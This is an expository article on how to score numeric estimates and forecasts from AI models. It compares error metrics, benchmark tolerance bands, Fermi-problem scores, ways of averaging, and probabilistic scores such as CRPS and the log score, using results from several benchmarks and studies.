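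**Sometimes the harm depends on the absolute size of the miss.** A forecast of 10 hospital patients when 20 arrive has the same log-ratio error as a forecast of 10,000 when 20,000 arrive, but the first leaves a hospital 10 beds short and the second leaves a country 10,000 short. The budget in the three-model example was another such case. Bosse and colleagues cite some epidemiologists who consider it an advantage that absolute error directs attention to the places and times with the most cases.

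One argument against absolute error is that it gives little weight to spotting a new wave while numbers are still low. When Bosse and colleagues rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on a log scale, missing the start of an upswing hurt a model's score more, and predicting continued growth after a peak hurt it less. They recommend using the log scale alongside the ordinary one, which seems right when both early warning and total burden matter.

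### Pass-or-fail tolerances

Many AI benchmarks avoid the choice between these formulas by marking each number right or wrong. The usual rule gives 1 point if the estimate falls within a band around the true value and 0 otherwise:

score = 1 if |x − y| ≤ b × |y|, otherwise 0

With b = 5%, a 4% miss gets full credit, while a 6% miss gets no more credit than a thousandfold miss. Setting b = 0 requires an exact match.

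Recent benchmarks use very different tolerances. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long data analyses, requires the same numeric value unless the answer key states a tolerance. Without one, an answer of 0.12 for 0.125 is wrong, and one wrong field makes the whole answer wrong. *SpatialBench* (2025), which uses biology data, sets a separate tolerance for each number. In its example, a count of 1,374,915 cells must be right to within 50, or about 0.004%. *CausalVerify* (2026), a test of causal analyses by language models, accepts any answer within 50%.

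*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses 55 calculators that doctors rely on for measures such as kidney function and risk scores. It accepts answers within 5% for calculators based on an equation and requires an exact match for those based on scoring rules. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tests 12 models on calculations from radiation therapy and related fields, and accepts answers within 0.5%, 1% or 2%, depending on the type of calculation.

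*WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on managing wireless networks, makes the cutoff less abrupt by giving partial credit. An answer scores 1.0 if it is off by up to 1%, 0.9 if off by up to 5%, 0.7 if off by up to 10%, and 0 beyond that.

| Benchmark | Score if 4% too low | Score if 6% too low | Score if 1,000 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LongDS-Bench*, no stated tolerance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
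| *SpatialBench*, cell-count example | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nusrat's *MedPhysBench* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Khandekar and colleagues' *MedCalc-Bench*, equations | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tong and colleagues' *WirelessBench* | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| *CausalVerify* | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*MedPhysBench* shows what the last column can hide, because Nusrat published the size of every miss by the best models. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes on its 300 questions. The next three models answered 600 questions each:

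| Model | Score | Errors in the answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | −90%, −13.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.5% | −13.4%, +1.1%, +2.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | +900%, +900%, +0.7%, +3.0% |

The −90% and +900% errors are decimal slips in a radiation dose, such as 6.828 gray instead of 0.6828. GPT-6.1 Sol scored above Gemini 4 Argon even though one of GPT's doses was ten times too low, while Gemini was never off by more than 13.4%. In all three of its failures, Gemini also followed a professional report on points where the benchmark's questions contradict the report or leave something open. The differences between these scores are not statistically significant, so readers can't tell from the table which model is safer. But someone choosing a model to check doses would want to know about the decimal slips, which the scores don't show.

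However, a tight band is better than log-ratio error at catching small mistakes that a model makes repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the same correction in 19 of 20 calculations of how long to run a treatment beam, which made those results 3.0% to 6.5% too high. Their log-ratio errors would be between 0.013 and 0.027, which are easy to overlook next to a single tenfold error. All 19 answers failed under the 1% band, but some would have passed under a 5% band like the one in *MedCalc-Bench*. Across all the calculations, 21 of the model's 38 failures were within 5% of the right answer, so the wider band would have raised its score from 93.7% to 97.2%.

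The width of the band doesn't always matter. *CausalVerify* recomputed its results with bands from 10% to 100%, and the models stayed in the same order throughout. Among analyses that ran successfully, the share with a wrong answer was 27.2% at the 10% band, 15.5% at 50% and 14.1% at 100%. Since doubling the band from 50% to 100% rescued so few answers, most of the remaining ones were badly wrong, but the pass rate doesn't show how badly. (A 100% band is also peculiar in itself. It accepts any estimate with the right sign that is too small, even one a million times too small, and rejects one that is 2.1 times too large.)

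Partial credit can be too harsh or too generous in edge cases. *WirelessBench* gives an automatic zero when the estimate and the true value have different powers of ten. Taken literally, that rule gives zero to an answer of 9.99 when the true value is 10.0, a miss of 0.1%. The percentage tiers can be too generous because radio engineers often state power in dBm, a logarithmic unit. An answer of 27 dBm instead of 30 is 10% too low by the formula and would earn 0.7, although it represents only about half the true power.

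Tong and colleagues report that 23% of all errors in their tests were confusions of units or magnitude, which a plain pass rate would not show. With that figure, a reader can tell a model that rounds carelessly from one that might set a transmitter to 1,000 times the right power.

Passing doesn't prove that a model used the right method, either. GPT-6 Luna passed 7 of the 20 hardest beam-calibration questions in *MedPhysBench*, but 4 of those 7 answers contained two errors that canceled out. For medical calculators, *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) graded the choice of formula, the patient data and the arithmetic separately, and tightened the tolerance on the arithmetic to rounding error. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones can also pass by luck.

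The answer key can also be wrong by more than the tolerance band. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. One was a conversion factor for patches of fentanyl, a strong opioid painkiller, which the audit changed from 0.13 to 2.4. A model that used the correct factor would have got about 18 times the benchmark's value for the patch and failed. Log-ratio errors would have shown a cluster of answers that were all about 18 times "too high", which would have been a clue that the key was wrong, while pass/fail scoring would have shown only zeros, as it would for a weak model.

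### Partial credit for Fermi problems

A band of 5% would make no sense for Fermi problems, whose answers come from multiplying a few rough assumptions. One problem in the 2021 dataset is to estimate how many liters of water a school uses in a week. With 7 days, 18 liters per student per day and 516 students, the answer is 65,016 liters, but another sensible set of assumptions could easily give half or twice that.

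Kalyan and colleagues introduced the dataset as a challenge for AI reasoning. They set aside 558 of its real problems for testing. The dataset also contains 10,000 synthetic problems built from 12 templates, such as "How many x fit in y?" Each problem comes with supporting facts and a short program that calculates the answer from them. They caution that the facts in the real problems are not always accurate and that each program shows only one possible approach.

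Their score, already used on the three-model example, is 1 minus a third of the size of the log-ratio error, with a floor at 0. A twofold miss scores 0.90, a tenfold miss 0.67, a hundredfold miss 0.33, and a miss of a thousandfold or more 0. Overestimates and underestimates by the same factor get the same score.

The Science Olympiad rule behind the continuous formula awards points in steps, with full points for any answer in the right order of magnitude. If that means having the same power of ten in scientific notation, an estimate of 1,100 gets full points when the truth is 9,000 but loses a third of them when the truth is 990. The continuous formula gives these estimates 0.70 and 0.98, which is much more sensible.

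The two versions are easy to mix up. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 with the continuous formula but described it as giving a full score to any answer in the right order of magnitude. Under that formula, only an exact answer earns the full score, and an answer eight times too high earns 0.70.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also used 500 Science Olympiad questions whose answer keys record only the power of ten. If the true answer is 9,000, the key lists 10³, so a perfect estimate appears nine times too high and would score only 0.68.

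The floor at zero limits how much one very wrong answer can lower an average, but it also makes very wrong answers indistinguishable from less wrong ones. When asked how many cigarettes people have smoked in all of history, a model in the 2021 experiments answered 100. The reference answer is about 10¹⁵, so the estimate was off by 13 orders of magnitude, yet it scored 0, the same as an estimate off by a factor of a thousand.

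High scores can be misleading too. The same model estimated that 100,000 people are in the air over Europe at any moment, which scored 0.98 because it was close to the reference answer of 85,090. The model calculated its estimate by multiplying 10,000 people by 10 "stations in Europe".

Because the score is generous, it needs a baseline. Kalyan and colleagues found that answering 1,000 to every question earns 0.22, about the same as the 0.21 their fine-tuned language models got by answering directly. Tolerance scores need a baseline for the same reason. On the hardest beam-calibration questions in *MedPhysBench*, the true answers vary so little that giving the same number every time is within tolerance on 29% of them.

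### The formulas side by side

The table shows how each metric scores estimates that are 2, 10 and 1,000 times too high or too low when the true value is 1,000. The scaled error assumes a baseline that misses by 500 on average. "Abs" means a number without its sign. The best score is zero in every row except the last two, where higher is better.

| Metric | Formula | 2× too high | 2× too low | 10× too high | 10× too low | 1,000× too high | 1,000× too low |
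|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | abs(x − y) | 1,000 | 500 | 9,000 | 900 | 999,000 | 999 |
| Squared error | (x − y)² | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 81,000,000 | 810,000 | 998,001,000,000 | 998,001 |
| Percentage error | abs(x − y) / y | 100% | 50% | 900% | 90% | 99,900% | 99.9% |
| Error divided by the estimate | abs(x − y) / x | 50% | 100% | 90% | 900% | 99.9% | 99,900% |
| Symmetric percentage error | 2 × abs(x − y) / (x + y) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 163.6% | 163.6% | 199.6% | 199.6% |
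| Scaled error | abs(x − y) / 500 | 2 | 1 | 18 | 1.8 | 1,998 | 2.0 |
| Log-ratio error | log₁₀(x / y) | +0.30 | −0.30 | +1 | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| Within 5% | 1 if abs(x − y) ≤ 0.05 × y, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fermi score | max(0, 1 − ⅓ × abs(log₁₀(x / y))) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

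## Averaging over many questions without hiding the large misses

The formulas so far score one answer at a time, but a benchmark has hundreds of answers. Readers usually want one number per model, so the evaluator must combine the misses. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model D is off by a factor of 5 every time. Model E is off by a factor of 1.26 on 90 questions and by a factor of 100 million on the other ten.

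| Summary of the 100 answers | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Mean size of log-ratio error | **0.70** | 0.89 |
| Median size of log-ratio error | 0.70 | **0.10** |
| Mean, with each error cut off at 5 | 0.70 | **0.59** |
| Mean Fermi score (higher is better) | 0.77 | **0.87** |
| Share off by more than 2 times | 100% | **10%** |
| Share off by more than 10 times | **0%** | 10% |
| Share off by more than 100 times | **0%** | 10% |

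The median doesn't reflect E's ten large misses, and it would still be 0.10 if there were 49 of them. Winsorizing, which caps errors at a fixed maximum, keeps these misses in the average but counts a miss of eight orders of magnitude as five, which is enough to put E ahead. The Fermi score does the same with a cap of three. E may well be the better model for someone who can spot and discard absurd answers, but not for someone who feeds the numbers straight into another program.

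### A study of 2.51 million answers

These choices matter a great deal in a study that Fortuna and Bertalanič published in November 2026. They asked 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download) 529 Fermi questions from the 2021 dataset and collected 2.51 million answers. Most models answered each question about 350 times.

The true answers run from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, although half of them lie between about 60 and 40 million. Averaging absolute errors would be pointless here, because the largest answers would swamp the rest. Taking logarithms fixes that, but the errors still have a very long tail. The median error was 1.86 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 72), the mean was 3.65 (a factor of about 4,500) and the maximum was 142. For their headline metric they therefore cut errors off at 5:

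headline error = average of min(|log-ratio error|, 5)

A single answer was right to the order of magnitude (defined as within a factor of about 3.2) on 12–34% of questions, depending on the model, and off by a factor of more than 100 on 30–63%.

These are small models. The largest has 72 billion parameters and 11 of the 15 have fewer than 15 billion. The experimenters also switched off the models' thinking modes and limited the length of answers, so the results don't describe frontier systems. They are still useful for showing what an average can conceal:

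| Model | Headline error | Median signed error | Off by more than 10 times | Off by more than 100 times | Off by more than 100 million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.87 | +1.46 | 78.1% | 62.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.87 | +1.50 | 76.8% | 59.8% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.85 | 0.00 | 52.3% | 33.8% | 9.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.69 | +0.01 | 47.5% | 30.5% | 8.7% |

Llama and Mistral tie on the headline metric, but Mistral gives 1.5 times as many answers that are off by a factor of more than 100 million. It also gives slightly fewer that are off by a factor of more than 100, so counting the misses beyond a single threshold wouldn't describe the difference either.

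The cutoff matters even for the best model, gpt-oss-20b. About a quarter of its headline error comes from the 8.7% of answers in the last column, each counted as 5. Counting them as 8, which is still too low, would raise the headline error from 1.69 to 1.95.

Qwen2.5 72B has a median signed error of exactly zero, and a third of its answers are more than 100 times off.

### Why thirty answers are barely better than one

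If a model's answers vary, an obvious remedy is to ask many times and average. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this by splitting each log-ratio error into three parts:

error of one answer = the model's overall bias + the extra error it makes on this question + random scatter

If the true value is 1,000 and a model answers 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000, the log-ratio errors are 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3. Their average, 2.0, is the error the answers share, and the scatter around it is −0.3, 0 and +0.3. Taking the geometric mean of the answers (the cube root of their product) removes the scatter but not the shared error, so the combined estimate is 100,000, which is still 100 times too high.

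How much averaging can help therefore depends on how much of the error is shared. If A is the variance of the shared error from question to question and B is the average variance of the scatter, the shared fraction is

ρ = A / (A + B)

and N answers are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. For the typical model ρ was 0.906, so thirty answers were worth 1.10. Teams of thirty copies of a model cut its headline error by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the cut would have been 74–79%.

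With the shared error and differences between runs removed, teammates' errors were essentially uncorrelated. The copies drew from the same wrong distribution and did not influence each other.

Averaging works when scatter is the main problem. On a separate set of 15 questions about how many objects fit in a container, gpt-oss-20b had a ρ of only 0.194, and averaging thirty answers cut its error by 21.7%. This may be why aggregating 16 predictions could help in *HouseholdBench* even though averaging thirty answers did so little on the earlier questions.

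Debate made answers agree much more closely but improved accuracy only slightly. When five copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own twice, the spread within teams fell by 93%, but the variance of the shared error fell by only 0.9%. The total gain over a single answer was 2.1%, and debate generated fifteen times as much text. Mixing different models did somewhat better. A mixture of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of one of those models, but none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the single best model.

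Another experiment shows how a cutoff can mislead someone comparing methods. The models listed the factors in their estimates, and a calculator multiplied them. The share of answers more than 100 times off rose from 51.5% to 66.9%, yet the measured variance of the shared error fell by 52%, which looks like a big improvement. Fortuna and Bertalanič warn that this drop can't be interpreted, because the cutoff lowers the measured value whenever scatter grows several times larger. For example, if two answers to a question have errors of +10 and −4, their average error is +3. A cutoff at 5 changes the errors to +5 and −4, which lowers the average to +0.5.

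### Estimates drift toward one million

Part of the shared error depends on the size of the quantity being estimated. All 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion. A line fitted to each model's errors typically crosses zero at around 10^6.3, so the estimates are pulled toward about two million. This pattern explains only about 17% of the variance in the shared error for the typical model, so correcting for size would leave most of that variance.

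Qwen2.5 72B can have a median signed error of zero because its overestimates of small quantities offset its underestimates of large ones. Its fitted line implies an estimate about 20 times too high when the true value is 100, and about 230 times too low when the true value is a trillion. Evaluators should therefore report signed bias separately for small, medium and large quantities, at least when the questions cover as wide a range as these.

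Combining several models doesn't remove the bias, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction. The average signed error was positive for all 15 models, so their consensus was as biased as the average model.

### Bad keys and missing answers

Some large misses or apparent biases come from the evaluation itself. The Science Olympiad answer keys record only the power of ten, which tends to make accurate estimates look too high. If the true answers are spread evenly on a log scale, this adds about half an order of magnitude to the average signed error. gpt-oss-20b's measured bias of −0.01 on those questions could therefore mean that the model's estimates are too low by a factor of about three. The offset is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't affect the measured scatter.

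Fortuna and Bertalanič also looked for mistakes in the main answer key. They flagged 29 of the 529 questions because the models roughly agreed with each other but were at least 1.5 orders of magnitude from the key. Only four of these had a value that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. But removing all 29 lowered the median error only from 1.86 to 1.78, so mistakes in the key aren't the main reason for the large misses.

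The software that reads the answers can also introduce errors. An early version of their software misread some numbers in scientific notation. Reading 3.2 × 10⁷ as 3.2, for example, would add an error of seven orders of magnitude that the model didn't make. They replaced the software and rescored every answer.

Averaging only the answers each model returned rewards a model for failing to answer questions it would have got wrong. A sixteenth model hit the length limit on 66–85% of its attempts and was excluded from all results. That seems right, since the questions it finished were probably not a random sample, and averaging over them could have made it look better than it was. When models have fewer missing answers, the evaluator can compare them on the questions they all answered and report how many answers are missing.

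### Geometric means in time-series benchmarks

Benchmarks for forecasting data series must also deal with some series being much harder to predict than others. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built TIME, a benchmark of 98 forecasting tasks, and tested 12 pretrained forecasting models on it. For each task, they divided the model's error by the error of a "seasonal-naive" forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, such as using last Monday's sales to predict next Monday's. A ratio below 1 means the model beat this simple method, however hard the task.

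They then combine the ratios with a geometric mean:

geometric mean = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

One argument for averaging error ratios with the geometric mean is that doubling and halving the baseline's error cancel out. If a model has twice the baseline's error on one task and half on another, the geometric mean of its ratios is 1, while the arithmetic mean is 1.25. Another is that the choice of baseline can't change the ranking. Suppose model P has errors of 2 and 20 on two tasks, and model Q has errors of 4 and 10. With a baseline whose errors are 2 and 20, the arithmetic mean of the ratios is 1.00 for P and 1.25 for Q. With a baseline whose errors are 4 and 10, it is 1.25 for P and 1.00 for Q, so the ranking reverses. Under the geometric mean, P and Q tie with either baseline.

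Qiao and colleagues also favor the geometric mean because it is more robust to outliers. But it can make a catastrophic failure look like ordinary poor performance. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasting methods on nine domains, using four small language models. In one setup, the language model reasoned about the context and then wrote the forecast itself. The health series was the percentage of flu-like illness, which ranges from 0 to 8, but Llama 3.1 8B answered in numbers of patients. Its squared error, in standardized units, reached 3 × 10¹⁴.

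The geometric mean over the nine domains was 606, while the arithmetic mean would have been about 3 × 10¹³. If Llama's health error had been 9.3, like that of Qwen2.5 7B, the geometric mean would have been about 19. Llama's actual error was 30 trillion times larger than that, but it raised the geometric mean only 32-fold because the formula takes a ninth root. On a benchmark with 98 tasks, the same ratio on a single task would raise the geometric mean by only 37%.

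The paper's tables for each domain show every error above 1,000 as "X". An appendix gives the values of some of these errors, which range from 2,000 to the 3 × 10¹⁴ mentioned earlier.

A geometric mean across domains also doesn't undo the effect of outliers on the average within each domain. Nguyen and colleagues use an ordinary mean over the forecasts in each domain. A few very inaccurate forecasts gave Chronos, a pretrained forecasting model, an error of 35 on agriculture, compared with 0.38 for TimesFM, another model. Chronos's overall score was 1.88, and TimesFM's was 0.86. If Chronos had matched TimesFM on agriculture, with its other results unchanged, its overall score would have been about 1.14.

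### What a score cap conceals

Nguyen and colleagues also used Context-is-Key, a benchmark of 71 tasks that come with helpful text. Its official scoring caps the error on each forecast at 5, in units of the series' typical range, so that a few huge errors can't dominate the average. Under this cap, a model with an error of 0.25 on 95% of forecasts and the maximum error of 5 on the rest averages about 0.49, the same as a model with an error of 0.49 every time. The average is also the same whether the failed forecasts miss by five times the typical range or by five million times.

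When language models wrote the forecasts directly, scores for a given prompting method varied about threefold between models on Context-is-Key, but by several orders of magnitude on the nine uncapped domains. The cap on Context-is-Key scores may explain some of this difference, though the tasks also differ, and Context-is-Key's text gives clearer hints about the right numbers.

Capping the error on each question keeps a single mistake in units from dominating a benchmark's average and hiding which model is better on the remaining questions. But a capped average should come with the number of forecasts that hit the cap.

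Small errors can also hide failures. Qiao and colleagues found that pretrained models tend to produce nearly flat forecasts on highly variable series, and that these forecasts may score competitively. In one example, TimesFM 2.5 had a scaled error of 0.66, which looks good, but its forecast missed the spikes altogether, so it would be useless to someone who needs to know about them.

### How much rankings change in practice

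Average ranks are another way to stop large errors from dominating. The evaluator ranks the models on each series and then averages each model's ranks. Ranking discards the size of every miss, so losing narrowly affects a model's rank as much as losing by a factor of a million. A model's average rank can also change when someone adds or removes a competitor.

*QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses average ranks to compare ten models on 1,290 series of traffic data from the payment platform Alipay. The ranking by absolute error had a Spearman correlation of 0.733 with the ranking by squared error, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). The table shows each model's place by average rank under both metrics, and its place by average absolute error.

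| Model | Average rank, absolute error | Average rank, squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossFormer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chronos-2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| PatchTST | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| TiRex | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| iTransformer | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| TSMixer | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| DLinear | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Exponential smoothing | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Seasonal naive | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that their main findings don't depend on the metric. That holds for the winner and for the weakest models, which account for most of the correlation. Among the six models in between, the correlation is −0.26. Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex are pretrained models that had never seen Alipay's data, while PatchTST, iTransformer and TSMixer trained on it. So for these six, whether it is worth training a model on your own data depends on the metric.

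The last two columns agree on the top eight places, which suggests that the pretrained models win often but lose badly on some series. On predictable series with a strong trend and little seasonality, Chronos-2 had a mean absolute error of 0.349, against 0.191 for PatchTST. Squaring the errors gives those losses more weight, and so does averaging the errors instead of the ranks. The six models' overall mean absolute errors range only from 0.299 to 0.322, so small changes can reorder them.

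Within the benchmark, the correlation between absolute and squared error ranged from 0.685 to 0.952 across 18 combinations of history length, forecast length and input type. Across types of series, it ranged from 0.442 for one hard-to-predict group to 0.976 for an easier one.

Other studies found closer agreement. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, report both geometric means and average ranks for 13 methods on 190 series. The top three methods are the same on both measures, and the correlation between the two rankings works out to about 0.96, but five pairs of methods swap places. For instance, TimesFM's forecasts had a better average rank after the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash revised them (5.63, against 5.76 for TimesFM alone) but a worse geometric mean (0.653 against 0.645). The revised forecasts had more severe outliers,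 and average ranks don't reflect the size of a miss.

A system that is far enough ahead can rank first on whichever metric the evaluator picks. In *TIMERSI* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent adapted TimesFM 3.0 to each of 198 tasks in TIME and a second benchmark, and the resulting system came first on all six metrics reported.

Rankings can also change with the level of averaging. In TIME, rankings based on whole tasks didn't match those based on individual variables within them, and Qiao and colleagues leave open which is better. Any overall average also favors models that do well on the most common kind of series. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *BEYOND STATIC LEADERBOARDS*, tested models separately on features such as trends and irregular events. On real series with a given feature, the models they picked this way did better than those chosen from an overall leaderboard.

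### What to report next to the average

No single summary handles all of these cases, but a few extra numbers would catch most of them. Next to any average, the evaluator can report:

- the share of answers off by more than 2, 10 and 100 times, which correspond to log-ratio errors larger than 0.30, 1 and 2 in size;
- the signed bias, both overall and by size of the true value;
- how many answers are missing, and how many hit a cutoff or cap;
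- the uncertainty in each figure, computed over questions.

For model E, the shares would be 10%, 10% and 10%, which shows that its misses are either small or enormous. For model D, they would be 100%, 0% and 0%. Splitting each share into overestimates and underestimates helps when one kind of error is more dangerous, as with a drug dose.

Repeated answers to the same question are not independent, so uncertainty should be computed over questions. In the Fermi study, Llama 3.1 8B gave 185,605 answers to only 529 questions. Treating every answer as independent would make the error bars more than ten times too narrow. The usual method is to draw 529 questions at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each one drawn, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times to see how much the score varies. Two models should be compared question by question, since they tend to miss the same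 ones. In that study, two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83.

Even a count of zero large misses needs an error bar. If a model answers 100 questions and is never off by more than a factor of 100, its true rate of such misses on similar questions could still be about 3%.

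## Scoring a full predictive distribution

Scoring only a point estimate doesn't measure how well a model represents its uncertainty, so an evaluator may ask for the whole predictive distribution. The two most common scores are CRPS (the continuous ranked probability score) and the log score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists both as strictly proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the distribution that matches their beliefs. The two scores can still rank imperfect forecasts differently, especially when one forecast is badly wrong.

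### CRPS

CRPS starts from the cumulative distribution F(x), the probability that the quantity is at most x. Picture a graph with the possible values along the bottom and F(x) climbing from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. Draw a second line for what happened, flat at 0 up to the true value y and flat at 1 from there on. A perfect forecast would match the second line exactly. CRPS takes the vertical gap between the two lines at each value, squares it, and adds up the squares along the whole axis:

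CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} is the second line, which equals 1 when x is at or above the true value and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier job example (60% for 10 minutes, 25% for 20 and 15% for 200), F is a staircase. It stands at 0.60 between 10 and 20 minutes, at 0.85 between 20 and 200, and at 1 after that. If the job takes 10 minutes, the gaps are 0.40 and 0.15:

0.40² × 10 + 0.15² × 180 = 5.65 minutes

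If it takes 200 minutes, the gaps are 0.60 and 0.85, and the score is 133.65 minutes. A forecaster who is certain of 10 minutes would score 0 if it takes 10 minutes and 190 if it takes 200. If the stated probabilities are right, a forecaster who reports them has an average score of 25.35, compared with 31 for the forecaster who is certain.

The 190 is the distance from 10 to 200. When a forecaster puts all the probability on one number, the gap between the forecast's and the outcome's cumulative curves is 1 from that number to the truth and 0 everywhere else, so CRPS equals the absolute error. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) value this property in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* because it puts point estimates and full distributions on the same scale.

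An equivalent formula is easier to use when a model supplies random samples:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the truth. The second offsets this by half the average distance between two draws, so that forecasters don't get a worse score for reporting real uncertainty.

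CRPS also depends on scale, as absolute error does. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, even a perfect forecaster has an expected CRPS of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. That is 5.6 on a question where σ is 10 and 564,000 on one where σ is a million. If a benchmark averages the two scores, the result depends almost entirely on the second question.

### The log score

For a continuous quantity, the log score uses the density f, which is the probability per unit at each possible value. On a graph of the density, find the true value on the horizontal axis and read off the height of the curve there. The log penalty is

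log penalty = −ln f(y)

The log score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and the penalty is infinite if that probability was zero. In the job example, the forecast lists only three possible times, and 15 minutes isn't one of them. If the job took 15 minutes, the log penalty would be infinite, while the CRPS would be only 6.65.

Gneiting gives the penalty for a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ as

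log penalty = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − m)² / (2σ²)

The first term is the price of being vague, and the second grows with the square of the miss.

Suppose a model forecasts a quantity on a base-10 log scale, where one unit is a factor of ten. Its forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it assigns about 95% probability to the true value being within a factor of ten of its central estimate.

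| Size of the miss, in orders of magnitude | CRPS | Extra log penalty due to the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 8 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 18 |

The first term makes the full log penalty 0.23 higher in every row. Once the truth is well outside the forecast, each further order of magnitude of error adds 1 to the CRPS, as it would for a point estimate. Increasing the miss from tenfold to a thousandfold multiplies the CRPS by 3.7 and the extra log penalty by nine.

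### Too severe or too lenient?

In this example, a miss of three orders of magnitude is six standard deviations, and the model assigned a probability of about one in 500 million to a miss at least that large. Its CRPS is 2.72, not much worse than the 2.44 for a model with the same central estimate but a wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 1. The log penalty is 18.2 for the first model and 5.4 for the second.

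The choice between CRPS and the log penalty can change which model ranks first. Suppose a confident model and a cautious model both give central estimates that are exactly right on nine questions and off by a factor of 1,000 on the tenth. The confident model has the better average CRPS (0.38 against 0.45), but the cautious model has the better average log penalty (1.37 against 2.03). If the tenth estimate were off by only a factor of ten, the confident model would score better on both.

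One reason to use the log score is that overconfidence can be harmful. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, suggest that it may be prudent for hospital bed capacity, for example, since planners might rather be too cautious than too confident. They describe CRPS as lenient toward both overconfidence and outliers.

An argument against the log score is that it can depend heavily on parts of the forecast that hardly anyone can estimate well. If the confident model moves 1% of its probability to a very wide bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3, the change is nearly invisible on a graph, but the log penalty for the thousandfold miss falls from 18.2 to 7.1. The CRPS falls only from 2.72 to 2.70. The log score improves by the same large amount whether that 1% reflects insight about rare disasters or just a habit of hedging.

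A flu forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cut the log score off at −10 so that a zero probability would not produce minus infinity. Bracher and colleagues point out that the cutoff makes the score improper. They also rescored 26 models from the 2016/2017 season. Two did fairly well on CRPS and absolute error but exceptionally badly on the log score, because their central estimates were good but their distributions were too narrow. The best three models were the same under every score.

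The other difference is whether near misses count. CRPS gives credit for probability placed close to the truth, and the log score doesn't. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% quantile | Log penalty | Approximate CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast F | 60 | 31.0 | 118 | **9.37** | 103.9 |
| Forecast G | 80 | 26.8 | 128 | 9.69 | **87.8** |

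F scores better on the log score because its wider distribution gave 190 a slightly higher probability, while G scores better on CRPS because it was closer to 190. If the count is the number of hospital beds needed, G was arguably the more useful forecast, since a hospital that prepared for G's 95% quantile would have had ten more beds than one that prepared for F's. Bracher and colleagues favor distance-sensitive scores for hard-to-predict outbreaks, but they accept that the log score may suit cases where one misguided forecast has severe consequences.

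The scores also differ in how they penalize errors in a forecast's width. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares pairs of forecasts that depart from the true distribution by equal amounts in opposite directions, one more uncertain than the other. The more uncertain forecast gets the better expected log score, but both get the same expected CRPS.

That result depends on what counts as an equal error. Suppose the truth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and two forecasters get the center right but state standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. Compared with a forecast that states the correct value, the narrow one adds 0.81 to the expected log penalty and the wide one adds 0.32. CRPS reverses the order, adding 0.046 for the narrow forecast and 0.092 for the wide one, because the gap between the forecast and true cumulative curves has the same shape in both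 cases but stretches over twice the distance for the wide forecast. CRPS therefore ranks a model that is twice as sure as it should be above one that is half as sure.

For safety estimates, where a confident thousandfold miss may be the main worry, this is a reason not to rely on average CRPS alone. (Versions of CRPS that give more weight to the tails are another option, which depends on the decision at stake.)

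### Taking logarithms before scoring

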